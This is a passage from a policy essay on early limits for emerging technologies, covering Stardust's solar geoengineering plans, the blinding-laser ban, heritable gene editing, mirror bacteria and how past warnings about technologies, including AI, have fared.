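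Few outside experts objected to the principles themselves. In SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit on solar geoengineering governance, pointed out that nobody independent would check whether Stardust followed them. She added that the company could not claim to be transparent while keeping its particle secret. Marianna Linz, Reflective's head of research, said Stardust was already violating its own principles because it had yet to share any specific information about its research.

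The company dealt with part of that complaint in May, when it released six papers describing two particles. One is a half-micron sphere of amorphous silica, a common food additive, and the other has a core of calcium carbonate, one of the materials SCoPEx was meant to study. Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, estimates that a million tons of particles a year would cool the planet by 0.5°C and cost about $10 billion.

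Specialists had mixed views of the papers in SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*. David Keith, who had helped lead SCoPEx, liked some of the chemistry but thought the method for dispersing particles was still "a few orders of magnitude" short of practical use. Ali Akherati of Reflective noted that Stardust had measured the chemical reactions at room temperature, whereas the stratosphere is very cold. He also expected sulphuric acid already in the stratosphere to coat the particles, which would then behave much like the sulphate droplets they were meant to improve on. Yedvab's 2025 prediction that the technology would be ready by the end of the decade looks optimistic in light of these criticisms.

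It is less clear whether Stardust has tested anything outdoors. In April, Linz understood that contained outdoor experiments were due to begin that month. But Paddison reported for CNN, in *This company says it can help cool the planet*, that by September the company had tested its particles only in the laboratory. Yedvab told her that the company hoped to start outdoor tests in the next few years, and only under government supervision. SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, a list of such projects, gives the status, dates and location of Stardust's test as undisclosed.

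The company has also tried to influence how governments would make decisions. In May its researchers and a Columbia University law professor proposed technical ways for several states to coordinate injections (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026, *From Particles to Policy*). On 3 December three of the same researchers and the professor argued in the online journal Lawfare that engineered particles could help build the measurement tools any decision would need (Kushnir, 2026, *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*). Better measurement would also be useful to opponents, but the essay gives governments a reason to support work on such particles before deciding whether to use them.

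### Did restraint hand the field to private companies?

Critics say the informal limits stopped open university research while secretive private work continued. Cautious academics gave up their experiments, while Make Sunsets launched balloons and Stardust raised more money than most university groups could hope to raise.

The charge is largely right about outdoor experiments. SPICE needed public funding, and SCoPEx had an advisory committee and a university's reputation to consider, so opponents could put pressure on both. They have fewer ways to put pressure on a company with venture capital, at least until it needs permission to fly. Losing SCoPEx was also a loss to science, because the experiment might have measured calcium carbonate in real stratospheric air, which would now help outsiders judge Stardust's second particle.

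But university research as a whole continued. An international project has compared geoengineering simulations since 2010, and the Degrees Initiative, a non-profit organisation, has funded 39 projects in 23 developing countries. In May 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced £56.8 million for 21 projects on cooling the climate. At Erbach's exchange rates that is €66 million, slightly more than the €64 million Stardust had raised in total. ARIA's outdoor experiments began in 2025, according to Atmos' *With Geoengineering, a Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream*.

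There is also no good evidence that restraint created Stardust. Its founders say they came to the idea while looking for ways to address the climate crisis. The informal limits delayed some open outdoor research by several years and did little to restrain companies, but they did not leave the field to companies alone. The norms still have some influence on Stardust, which needs governments as customers. Under criticism, it has disclosed what its particles are made of and promised to test only under government supervision.

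### What should the limit cover?

The proposals now in circulation differ mostly in how they treat research.

| Limit | What it covers | Small outdoor experiments | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity decision, 2010 | Geoengineering that may affect biodiversity | Allowed, with conditions | Adopted, not binding |
| Non-use agreement, 2022 | Deployment, outdoor tests, patents, public research funding | Forbidden | No country has adopted it |
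| Climate Overshoot Commission, 2023 | Work that risks significant harm across borders | Allowed | Recommendation |
| US state bans | Outdoor releases | Forbidden | Law in four states by May 2026 |
| EU Council statement, 2026 | Deployment | Left open | Political statement |

A group of academics proposed the *non-use agreement* in 2022, and hundreds of researchers have signed a letter supporting it. In July 2025 all 54 African countries reaffirmed their support for such an agreement. The French Academy of Sciences opposes research on specific methods, because that research might make solar geoengineering seem normal and discourage emission cuts.

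The argument for non-use is partly Collingridge's. Outdoor research requires developing particles and aircraft, and those who build them will want them used, so it is best to stop while few people have an interest in continuing. Supporters of non-use also doubt that any institution could manage the world's temperature fairly for a century. Chukwumerije Okereke, a professor of global governance, told Paddison he feared that rich countries and private investors would make the decisions instead of poor countries.

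Opponents reply that a government facing a catastrophic heatwave might use the technology anyway, with less idea of what it would do. The agreement also doesn't say how it could be lifted, so SRM360 considers it a ban. It would bind only the countries that signed. If the most open research programmes stopped and others continued, people would know less about a technology that somebody was still developing. Supporters can fairly answer that the existing informal limits did not cover companies, whereas their agreement would also rule out patents and deployment.

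Talati and others want research to continue under independent rules. Her group, the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, wrote in *Reading the Signals* that "a campaign is not governance", referring to Stardust's publicity, but also that research must proceed. The world is on course for 2.4°C of warming even if countries carry out their plans in full, so governments may have to choose between the dangers of that warming and those of solar geoengineering, and will need to know more about both. Dakota Gruener of Reflective told the podcast host Roberts that researchers are not on course to learn enough, fast enough.

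The physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert told Paddison that small experiments could not show how the Earth would respond to full-scale use. Reflective's own estimates partly support this. It expects small outdoor experiments to reduce uncertainty about cooling by about 25%, and a later phase costing up to $1.14 billion to reduce it by about 66%. These figures do not cover uncertainty about the monsoons. The rules are also weak so far, because the Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform, which several organisations set up in 2026, is voluntary. Still, research could show that a particle damages the ozone layer or cannot be dispersed, which would be worth knowing before anyone came to depend on it.

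The third option is to forbid deployment and leave research open. The European Union's member states took this position on 21 April 2026 in the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on EU energy and climate diplomacy*. Erbach reports that they called for a moratorium on deployment, close monitoring of geoengineering projects and full use of the precautionary principle, while continuing to discuss international rules, including rules for research. The Climate Overshoot Commission, a non-governmental body, and the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, also support research and a moratorium on large-scale use.

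Accepting this moratorium means giving up almost nothing today, because nobody is able to deploy. It might also reassure people that an experiment is not the start of something larger, which could have helped SCoPEx. Those who favour non-use object that it still allows the research that will make deployment possible. Scientists also may not be able to assess the full effects of large-scale use until someone tries it, so the first years of deployment would also be an experiment. In Reflective's plan, the final phase of research is the start of cooling. A moratorium that lasts until the science is complete would therefore never end. Ending it sooner would require stating how much ignorance is acceptable, which the EU's statement does not do.

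Even so, combining a moratorium on deployment with independently governed research seems the best of these options for now. It keeps the limit on deployment, which sacrifices little, and avoids more cancelled experiments like SPICE and SCoPEx.

### Why nobody has deployed it

No government or company has tried to cool the planet since 2010, but the limits may have had little to do with that. The necessary aircraft do not exist, deployment would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, many scientists doubt it would be safe, and no country promotes large-scale use. Any one of these might have prevented an attempt even without the biodiversity convention's decision. Other possible causes often make it hard to tell whether a rule prevented something.

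The effect on experiments is easier to establish, because SPICE and SCoPEx had plans, funding and equipment and then stopped. So the informal limits worked best on small, open projects whose leaders were willing to listen to objections. These were also the projects that least needed stopping, because they could not have changed the climate.

No government that has suitable aircraft and wants a cooler climate has yet tested the limits. Interest in deliberately intervening in the climate is growing, and in October 2026 more than 250 people met in Iceland for a three-day summit on the subject. In Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), Joshua Elliott, one of the organisers, explained the change in mood by saying that the world had passed every reasonable threshold for its existing approach to climate change.

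## Have bans adopted in advance held?

Some early bans have faced harder tests than the limits on solar geoengineering. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, when prototypes existed but armies had hardly used them. Scientists declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible to edit the genes of future children, and three years later a scientist announced that he had done it. Since 2024, researchers have been trying to rule out the creation of mirror bacteria, which nobody is likely to be able to make for years.

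### Blinding lasers

By 1995 armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. Some were also developing portable lasers that could permanently damage a person's eyes from far away. A Chinese state company was offering one for sale, and the US Army was working on another to mount on rifles.

That October, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, added a protocol on lasers. It bans countries from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The protocol took effect in 1998, and more than 100 countries have joined it.

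Governments found the ban easy to accept partly because it was narrow. They could keep laser rangefinders, laser guidance systems, lasers that disable an enemy's sensors, and "dazzlers" that blind people only briefly. The protocol exempts blindness caused as a side effect of these uses, and it does not forbid developing or owning blinding lasers. Armies lost little military value and also stood to gain, since an enemy could have used cheap lasers against their pilots.

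Public revulsion helped bring about the ban on blinding lasers. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had been consulting doctors and weapons experts since 1989, argued that deliberately causing incurable blindness was needlessly cruel. In 1995 Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes. The United States had resisted a ban, but it changed its policy that September, and the Pentagon cancelled its rifle-mounted laser the following month.

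There is no confirmed case of an army using a banned laser in war since then. But the protocol does not provide for inspections, and compliance is hard to judge in borderline cases because a laser that dazzles at one distance may cause injury at a shorter one. In 2018 the United States accused China of pointing lasers at its aircraft near Djibouti and slightly injuring two airmen's eyes, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had used a laser that temporarily blinded some of its sailors. The cancellation of the American weapon is the best evidence that the campaign changed anything. Armies may not have wanted these weapons very much, which would have made the ban easier to follow.

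### Edited babies

The gene-editing tool CRISPR, which biologists developed in 2012, made it much easier to change DNA at a chosen place. A child born from an edited early embryo can pass the change on to later generations. In a draft report in October 2015, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a moratorium on such editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society. The committee warned that heritable changes would "renew eugenics" (UN News, 2015).

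In December an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad consensus in society that the proposed use was appropriate.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already safely prevent fathers from passing it on, so the editing exposed the girls to a large risk for little benefit. The edits also did not reproduce the natural mutation he was trying to copy.

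The norm against heritable genome editing failed to stop He Jiankui partly because the technique was widely available and the only other things he needed were a fertility clinic and willing couples. Chinese guidelines already forbade the experiment, but a court later found that he had used forged ethics documents. Several American scientists had heard about his plans, and some urged him not to go ahead, but they had no obvious authority to alert.

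In the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of a September 2025 workshop in Washington, the legal scholar Alta Charo says she thinks that regulators, science academies and professional societies might have forestalled He Jiankui if they had routinely shared their concerns. She also criticises the 2015 summit for never defining "societal consensus", because she considers a moratorium without criteria for ending it a veiled call for prohibition. In 2017, a committee that she co-chaired would instead have allowed trials against serious diseases if there was no reasonable alternative and oversight was stringent. He Jiankui cited that committee's report in support of his plan although his experiment did not meet its conditions, so even clear conditions need someone to check that they are met.

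The norm had more influence after He Jiankui broke it. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China made it a crime to implant edited embryos. When the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he did not go ahead. Apart from a third child from He's experiment, nobody announced another edited baby in the next seven years. Fear of punishment probably contributed, but so did a lack of demand, since most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by having their embryos tested.

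In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing, whereas the 2015 declaration had no end date. But American start-ups were already preparing to develop it commercially. One of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million that year and said it would study safety before attempting a pregnancy. Since late 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of heritable editing, so these companies will have to get the law changed or work abroad. They are easier to regulate than He Jiankui, who worked in secret, because they have announced their aims and found investors. But this also means that the norm against heritable editing has organised opponents for the first time.

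### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their DNA from right-handed units and their proteins from left-handed ones. A *mirror bacterium* would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once. Scientists, however, might eventually build one.

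In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). They reasoned that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and would recognise reversed molecules poorly. In experiments, mirror proteins are hard to cut into the fragments that immune cells need to examine, and they do not reliably provoke antibodies. Ordinary bacteria often enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and the immune system clears them. Mirror bacteria might instead multiply until they killed their host. They would not need to be adapted to a particular species, so the same bacterium could infect people, animals and plants.

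The viruses and many of the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would also have trouble attacking mirror bacteria. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, but some nutrients have no handedness, and Adamala and colleagues think there are enough of these for the bacteria to grow in many environments, including inside a host. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and said that most of them had been sceptical at first.

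A 1992 letter to *Science*, quoted in Smith's *Opening remarks* to the 2025 Washington workshop, warned that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. The letter urged scientists to think carefully before starting work on such organisms. Scientists began the work anyway, with some government funding. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to teams at Yale and the University of California, San Diego, that wanted to build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). Chinese and European funders supported related work.

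Some of those who signed the warning had themselves wanted to make a mirror cell. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, told Zimmer (2024) that making one would have meant making "a second tree of life". The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who studies the risks of biotechnology, began to take the danger seriously as the technology advanced, and raised it with biosecurity specialists. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* reported that Adamala gave up her own work toward a mirror cell in 2023. She knew the subject and had a professional interest in finding the argument wrong, so her decision gives the argument some support, though it does not prove it.

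The signatories also rejected Asilomar's main safeguard, the use of weakened bacteria. A weakened mirror strain might still escape through evolution or human error. Even if it never did, other scientists could copy the method and leave out the weakness. So Adamala and colleagues recommended against creating any mirror organism unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

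### Promises not to build them

Support for this position grew quickly in 2025. In February, researchers, funders and policymakers at the Asilomar anniversary meeting signed a statement that mirror life "should not be created" unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, according to Think Global Health. Scientists met again at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and then in Manchester, where they discussed which research to restrict. Several American funders promised not to pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, and one of them, Renaissance Philanthropy, published its reasons in November. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, ten years after it had recommended one on heritable editing. Charo pointed out that nobody has the power to enforce the new moratorium either.

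Some of this agreement is less independent than it looks. Eleven of the signatories advise the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up to continue the discussion. The fund paid for the National Academies workshop and supports a policy group at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A better check came from Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety, which examined the scientists' analysis and supported its main findings, according to Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*. (Relman signed the original warning.)

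Governments have moved more slowly. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that governments had not yet set out policy responses, but their paper appeared on 31 July 2026, three days after the White House released its ban on federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Britain's research funding agency has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse, although the British government has since promised to work on the risks. An American non-profit and a Chinese arms control association have jointly called for national and international rules, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026).

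*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, treats cooperation with China as essential. It advises the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. It also opposes secrecy, because the materials and skills are available worldwide and hidden research would make other countries suspicious. Szilard's situation was different, because his side expected to need an atomic bomb if Germany got one. A country that built mirror bacteria would endanger its own people and crops as well as everyone else's, so it has little reason to match a rival. However, some government may not believe this and may think it could control such a weapon.

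These promises have required little sacrifice so far, because nobody appears to be trying to create mirror bacteria. Their clearest effect is that scientists who had been working toward the goal have stopped. The expense of the work makes the ban easier to keep for now. Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that it would take more than ten years, though they think a concerted effort with $500 million to $1 billion might shorten that. The signatories' technical report estimated that success within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. By either estimate, a lone scientist with a clinic's resources, like He Jiankui, could not do it, and funders are well placed to block it. But the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that continued progress could make the work cheaper and less complex, as reported in BBC Science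 Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*.

### Where should the line go?

Sebastian Oehm, who signed the warning and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, told BBC Science Focus that making a mirror cell requires both the ingredients and the recipe. The ingredients are the mirror molecules, and the recipe would come from a different field, in which biologists are trying to build an ordinary living cell from non-living parts. Most people in both fields have no interest in mirror bacteria, and a rule that stopped all their work would have serious drawbacks.

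The biochemist Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, made this objection in *Nature* in September 2025. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly and usually reacts to them only mildly, so drug developers are testing dozens as treatments. Zhu (2025) also suggests using them to store data, break down plastic and make calorie-free sweeteners. He thinks the danger is too distant to justify limits on basic research. His group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and a living cell would need hundreds to thousands of different components. He argues that banning research this early would be like banning gene cloning long before it produced insulin. He adds that if scientists imposed moratoria for possibilities this remote, they would also need them in physics, chemistry and computer science.

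Adamala and colleagues explicitly recommended no new restrictions on making mirror proteins and nucleic acids for other purposes, and Zhu supports preventing the creation of harmful mirror organisms, so the two sides are closer than the title of Zhu's article, *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, suggests. But Zhu has reason to worry about how others will apply the limits. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that some funders now want the synthetic biology they support to avoid *enabling* mirror life, and a cautious official could read "enabling" very broadly. The American order on gain-of-function research led to the suspension of tuberculosis projects in much the same way.

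The main dispute is about the steps in between.

| Step | State in 2026 | Main positions |
|---|---|---|
| Small mirror proteins and pieces of DNA | Already made, some sold commercially | Both sides want research to continue |
| Mirror ribosome | Several years away, by Zhu's 2025 estimate | Zhu wants it for drug discovery, others see a possible red line |
| Ordinary cell built from non-living parts | Not yet achieved | Adamala and colleagues would allow most of this research, Zhu would review the rules once it succeeds |
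| Complete mirror genome or full set of mirror proteins | Not yet achieved | Adamala and colleagues would prevent it |
| Mirror bacterium | Does not exist | Nearly everyone opposes creating a dangerous one |

A *ribosome* is the structure in a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror version could make mirror proteins far faster than chemists can, which is why Zhu has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016. A mirror ribosome would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to make. At the National Academies workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested that creating one might be a red line, while others noted that large technical hurdles might remain afterwards. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity specialist at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one, but could accept one that was never put into a cell. That condition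 would be hard to enforce once many laboratories had mirror ribosomes.

Zhu proposes waiting to make rules until someone first assembles an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He says there will still be time then, because building the mirror version from scratch would be much harder. Kalra and colleagues disagree with this kind of approach because they see few reliable warning signs and fear that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

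An ordinary synthetic cell, the checkpoint in Zhu's plan, would be a conspicuous warning sign if its makers published it. The more mirror parts already existed, the less time it would leave, and if chemists keep improving those parts, much of the remaining work could be done by then. The plan is therefore safest with some limit on the most advanced mirror parts, but Zhu opposes that kind of early restriction.

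Oehm argues that regulators should not draw the line just before the final bad outcome, because even a small violation would then be dangerous. A limit on the length of mirror DNA would follow this advice by letting suppliers sell pieces containing a few genes, but nothing close to a whole genome. It would leave most drug research unaffected, and suppliers could check orders without guessing the customer's purpose. It would not settle the dispute about the ribosome, which is both the useful tool and the dangerous step. For the ribosome, a temporary pause with a review date seems easier to defend than a permanent ban, since the medical benefits, like the risks, are still mostly predictions.

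Charo advises defining any such rule precisely. Some American bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s defined a fetus so loosely that they also covered embryos, and early bans on human cloning often stopped laboratory work that had nothing to do with making babies.

### Testing the danger without creating it

The case for all these limits depends on a prediction that some scientists doubt. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work against mirror bacteria, because handedness does not affect how they act. Zhu argues that the immune system might recognise a whole mirror bacterium by its complex sugars, even if it missed the proteins, because the handedness of these sugars is less uniform than that of proteins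 or DNA.

Testing directly whether mirror bacteria are dangerous would require creating one, which is what everyone is trying to prevent, and exposing an animal to it. In the 1970s, virologists could test recombinant bacteria on mice because, if they were wrong about the danger, the likely result was that some mice would get sick. Even if a mirror bacterium proved harmless to one species, that would be little evidence that it was safe for thousands of others.

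Researchers can instead run experiments that don't require a mirror organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience is offering grants for such experiments, on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules and which antibiotics would still work. Its computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would be effective, contrary to Perrin's expectation. A detection method would also help, and Nield (2026) reports in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now have one.

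These experiments are worth doing soon, but they have limits. A single mirror protein may behave differently from a whole bacterium covered in sugars. To make the test more realistic, researchers would have to combine more mirror parts, as would someone building a mirror cell. A mirror ribosome would allow better experiments for the same reason that it would be a dangerous step. Adamala and colleagues therefore recommend that research on the risks stop short of making any key precursor, and that any work on countermeasures be open and international.

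Sceptics will find it hard to get the ban lifted, because Adamala and colleagues would require compelling evidence of safety and the ban rules out the most direct way of getting it. Tests on parts of mirror bacteria could still weaken the case for the ban considerably, for instance if they showed that several kinds of animal mount strong defences against the mirror versions of common bacterial molecules. Nobody has said how many such results would be enough. It would help if the organisers of the next round of meetings settled that before the results come in, while few laboratories have anything to lose from the answer.

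## How often have early warnings proved right, including those about AI?

Zhu's fear that moratoria would spread to every remote possibility is reasonable if most early warnings turn out to be false. Hansen and Tickner made the best attempt at a count in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms or excessive regulation, and concluded that only four were real false alarms.

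### Four out of 88

Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if it met two conditions. A government had to have acted on the suspected risk, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label. Later evidence also had to show, with at least "high confidence", that the suspected danger did not exist. They took that phrase from a climate science scale, where it means a probability of 67% to 95%. Most of the 88 cases failed one condition or the other.

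| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk (about a third) | There was a hazard and people or nature were exposed to it | Acid rain |
| Jury still out (about a third) | The evidence was uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Unregulated alarm | Nobody restricted anything | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics had looked at one hazard and ignored others | Nuclear power |
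| Trade-off between risks | Removing one danger would have created another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm (four cases) | A government acted against a danger that was not there | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms concerned a crop disease that American officials expected to return in 1971, the sweetener saccharin, which the United States labelled as a possible cause of cancer in 1977, and the treatment of food with radiation, which American regulators were slow to allow.

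The swine flu case shows how reasonable a false alarm can look. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford set aside $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people received the vaccine before the programme ended. The epidemic never came, and the vaccinations led to some deaths.

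One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. By some accounts, the head of the CDC and a few colleagues discussed this during a coffee break and rejected it, because people might die while the vaccine was being distributed. Waiting did carry that risk, but storing the vaccine would have limited the damage if the forecast was wrong.

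### What the count leaves out

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count weakens the critics' case, since the critics had chosen the examples and most did not hold up as false alarms. But it does not show that 84 of the 88 warnings were right, because about 30 concerned real risks and about as many were unresolved. Excluding the unresolved cases, there was roughly one false alarm for every seven real risks.

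Even that ratio depends on disputed judgements. In *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox 2007), a reply to an earlier version of the study, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that the study called many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and uncertain statistical associations as known causes. Cox argued that a danger that does not exist could count as real by such standards.

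It is also hard to confirm that a warning was a false alarm, because absence of harm is difficult to prove. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not a cause of cancer. Some of the cases they left unresolved may have been settled since. In 2024, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

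The study is also about how often governments regulate for no reason, which is different from how often warnings are right. The claim that a childhood vaccine caused autism was false, but it does not count as a false alarm in the study because no government restricted the vaccine. The total therefore leaves out false warnings that governments did not act on. Most of the 88 cases came from a few writers who were complaining about regulation, and they had little reason to collect warnings that did not lead to any.

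Most of the cases also concerned pollutants and products already in use, so researchers could measure how much of a chemical people were exposed to and whether they fell ill. A warning about a capability that does not exist yet can be wrong about the harm and also about whether anyone will ever build it.

### Warnings that people forget

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that could assemble objects atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that if such machines escaped and fed on living things, they might multiply until they destroyed the natural world. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, cited self-replicating machines as one reason to abandon some kinds of research.

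Drexler later played the danger down. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that factories working at this scale would not need machines that copy themselves. They thought it very unlikely that anyone would make a runaway replicator by accident, because building one would take deliberate and difficult engineering. Forty years after the book, nobody has built one.

The nanotechnology alarm was almost certainly wrong as a warning about an accident that scientists should prepare for. It has not been strictly refuted, since Drexler and Phoenix still thought that someone might misuse the technology on purpose. Hansen and Tickner's study would not have counted the alarm against precaution, because no government restricted the research.

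Warnings like this are forgotten because no particular day proves them wrong. Historians look for whoever predicted a feared capability once it arrives, as they did with Szilard. If it never arrives, there is no disaster to investigate, and the people who gave the warning move on to other subjects. A warning without a date is especially easy to forget because its author can always say that the danger is still to come. Any tally that relies on famous cases will therefore make early warnings look more accurate than they are. Successful prevention has the opposite effect because it makes correct warnings look wrong, but it requires someone to have acted, and people ignore most warnings.

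### What followed the warnings about AI

The warnings about AI are recent enough that people still remember the ones that proved wrong. Several also came with dates or a definite action.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI published only a small version at first, because it feared people would use the full version to impersonate others and to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment in responsible publication. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

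GPT-2 did little harm, but its successors were useful to propagandists. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that had used its models, though none had gained much of an audience. So OpenAI had identified a real kind of misuse several years before it mattered, when its model was still too weak to be much use for it. The delay in releasing the full model lasted nine months and had few downsides. It could not have lasted much longer, because outsiders could copy the model cheaply.

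The best-known warning came in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 1,000 people, including Elon Musk and many AI researchers, signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be verifiable and to "include all key actors", with governments imposing it if the companies would not. They asked whether people should risk machines flooding the news with propaganda, taking all the jobs, or eventually replacing humans.

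No laboratory paused. Musk announced his own AI company that July, and within about a year several of OpenAI's competitors had systems as good as GPT-4. The signatories had wanted time to write safety rules before the systems became dangerous. They had not predicted a catastrophe within the six months, so the absence of one is little evidence about whether they were right.

The US Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a draft bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes the letter at length to support a halt on building data centres until Congress passes laws on AI. The bill also lists remarks from 2026 by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Both said they would support slowing down if others did the same, so three years after the letter, the main obstacle to a pause was still the need to include everyone.

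Amodei had given a more specific warning in July 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems would supply the knowledge to let many more people carry out large biological attacks. That period ended in July 2026, and there has been no known attack of this kind. But he was forecasting what AI would make possible, and AI could have this capability even if no one has used it for an attack.

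Anthropic's own experience is more informative. In May 2025, near the start of the period Amodei had named, the company added safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, reported in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nine months of effort, including a large trial, had produced no compelling evidence that the risk was high either. In Hansen and Tickner's terms, the jury is still out. The forecast was about right on when companies would no longer be able to rule out the danger, but nobody has yet shown whether it was right about the danger itself.

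Forecasts about cyberattacks have done better. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known weaknesses, which would mean more attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months, not years. On 3 November NCSC chief executive Richard Horne warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses, although software companies were finding and fixing far more of them.

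Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software, originally written for authorised security tests, that searches for weaknesses on its own. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the typical attacker gained no new kind of ability. The attacks were also easy to detect. The NCSC judged that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

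This is a good result for the forecasters, with two qualifications. First, their prediction was fairly safe: criminals would use a cheap new tool to do more of what they already did. Second, evidence can arrive late even where people are watching closely, as attacks had already been rising for weeks when Horne warned about the future.

The finding that nothing was novel may not last. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, and nobody had planted a flaw in it for them to find. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) gives a more serious warning, that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. By the end of 2028 it should be possible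 to say whether that was right.

### Three ways to be wrong

A warning can be wrong about the danger or its timing, and one that is right about both can still come with the wrong remedy.

| Warning | Was the danger real? | Was the date right? | Did the remedy suit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu, 1976 | No | No | No, storing the vaccine would have been safer |
| Runaway nanomachines, 1986 | Probably not as an accident | None given | Nobody adopted one |
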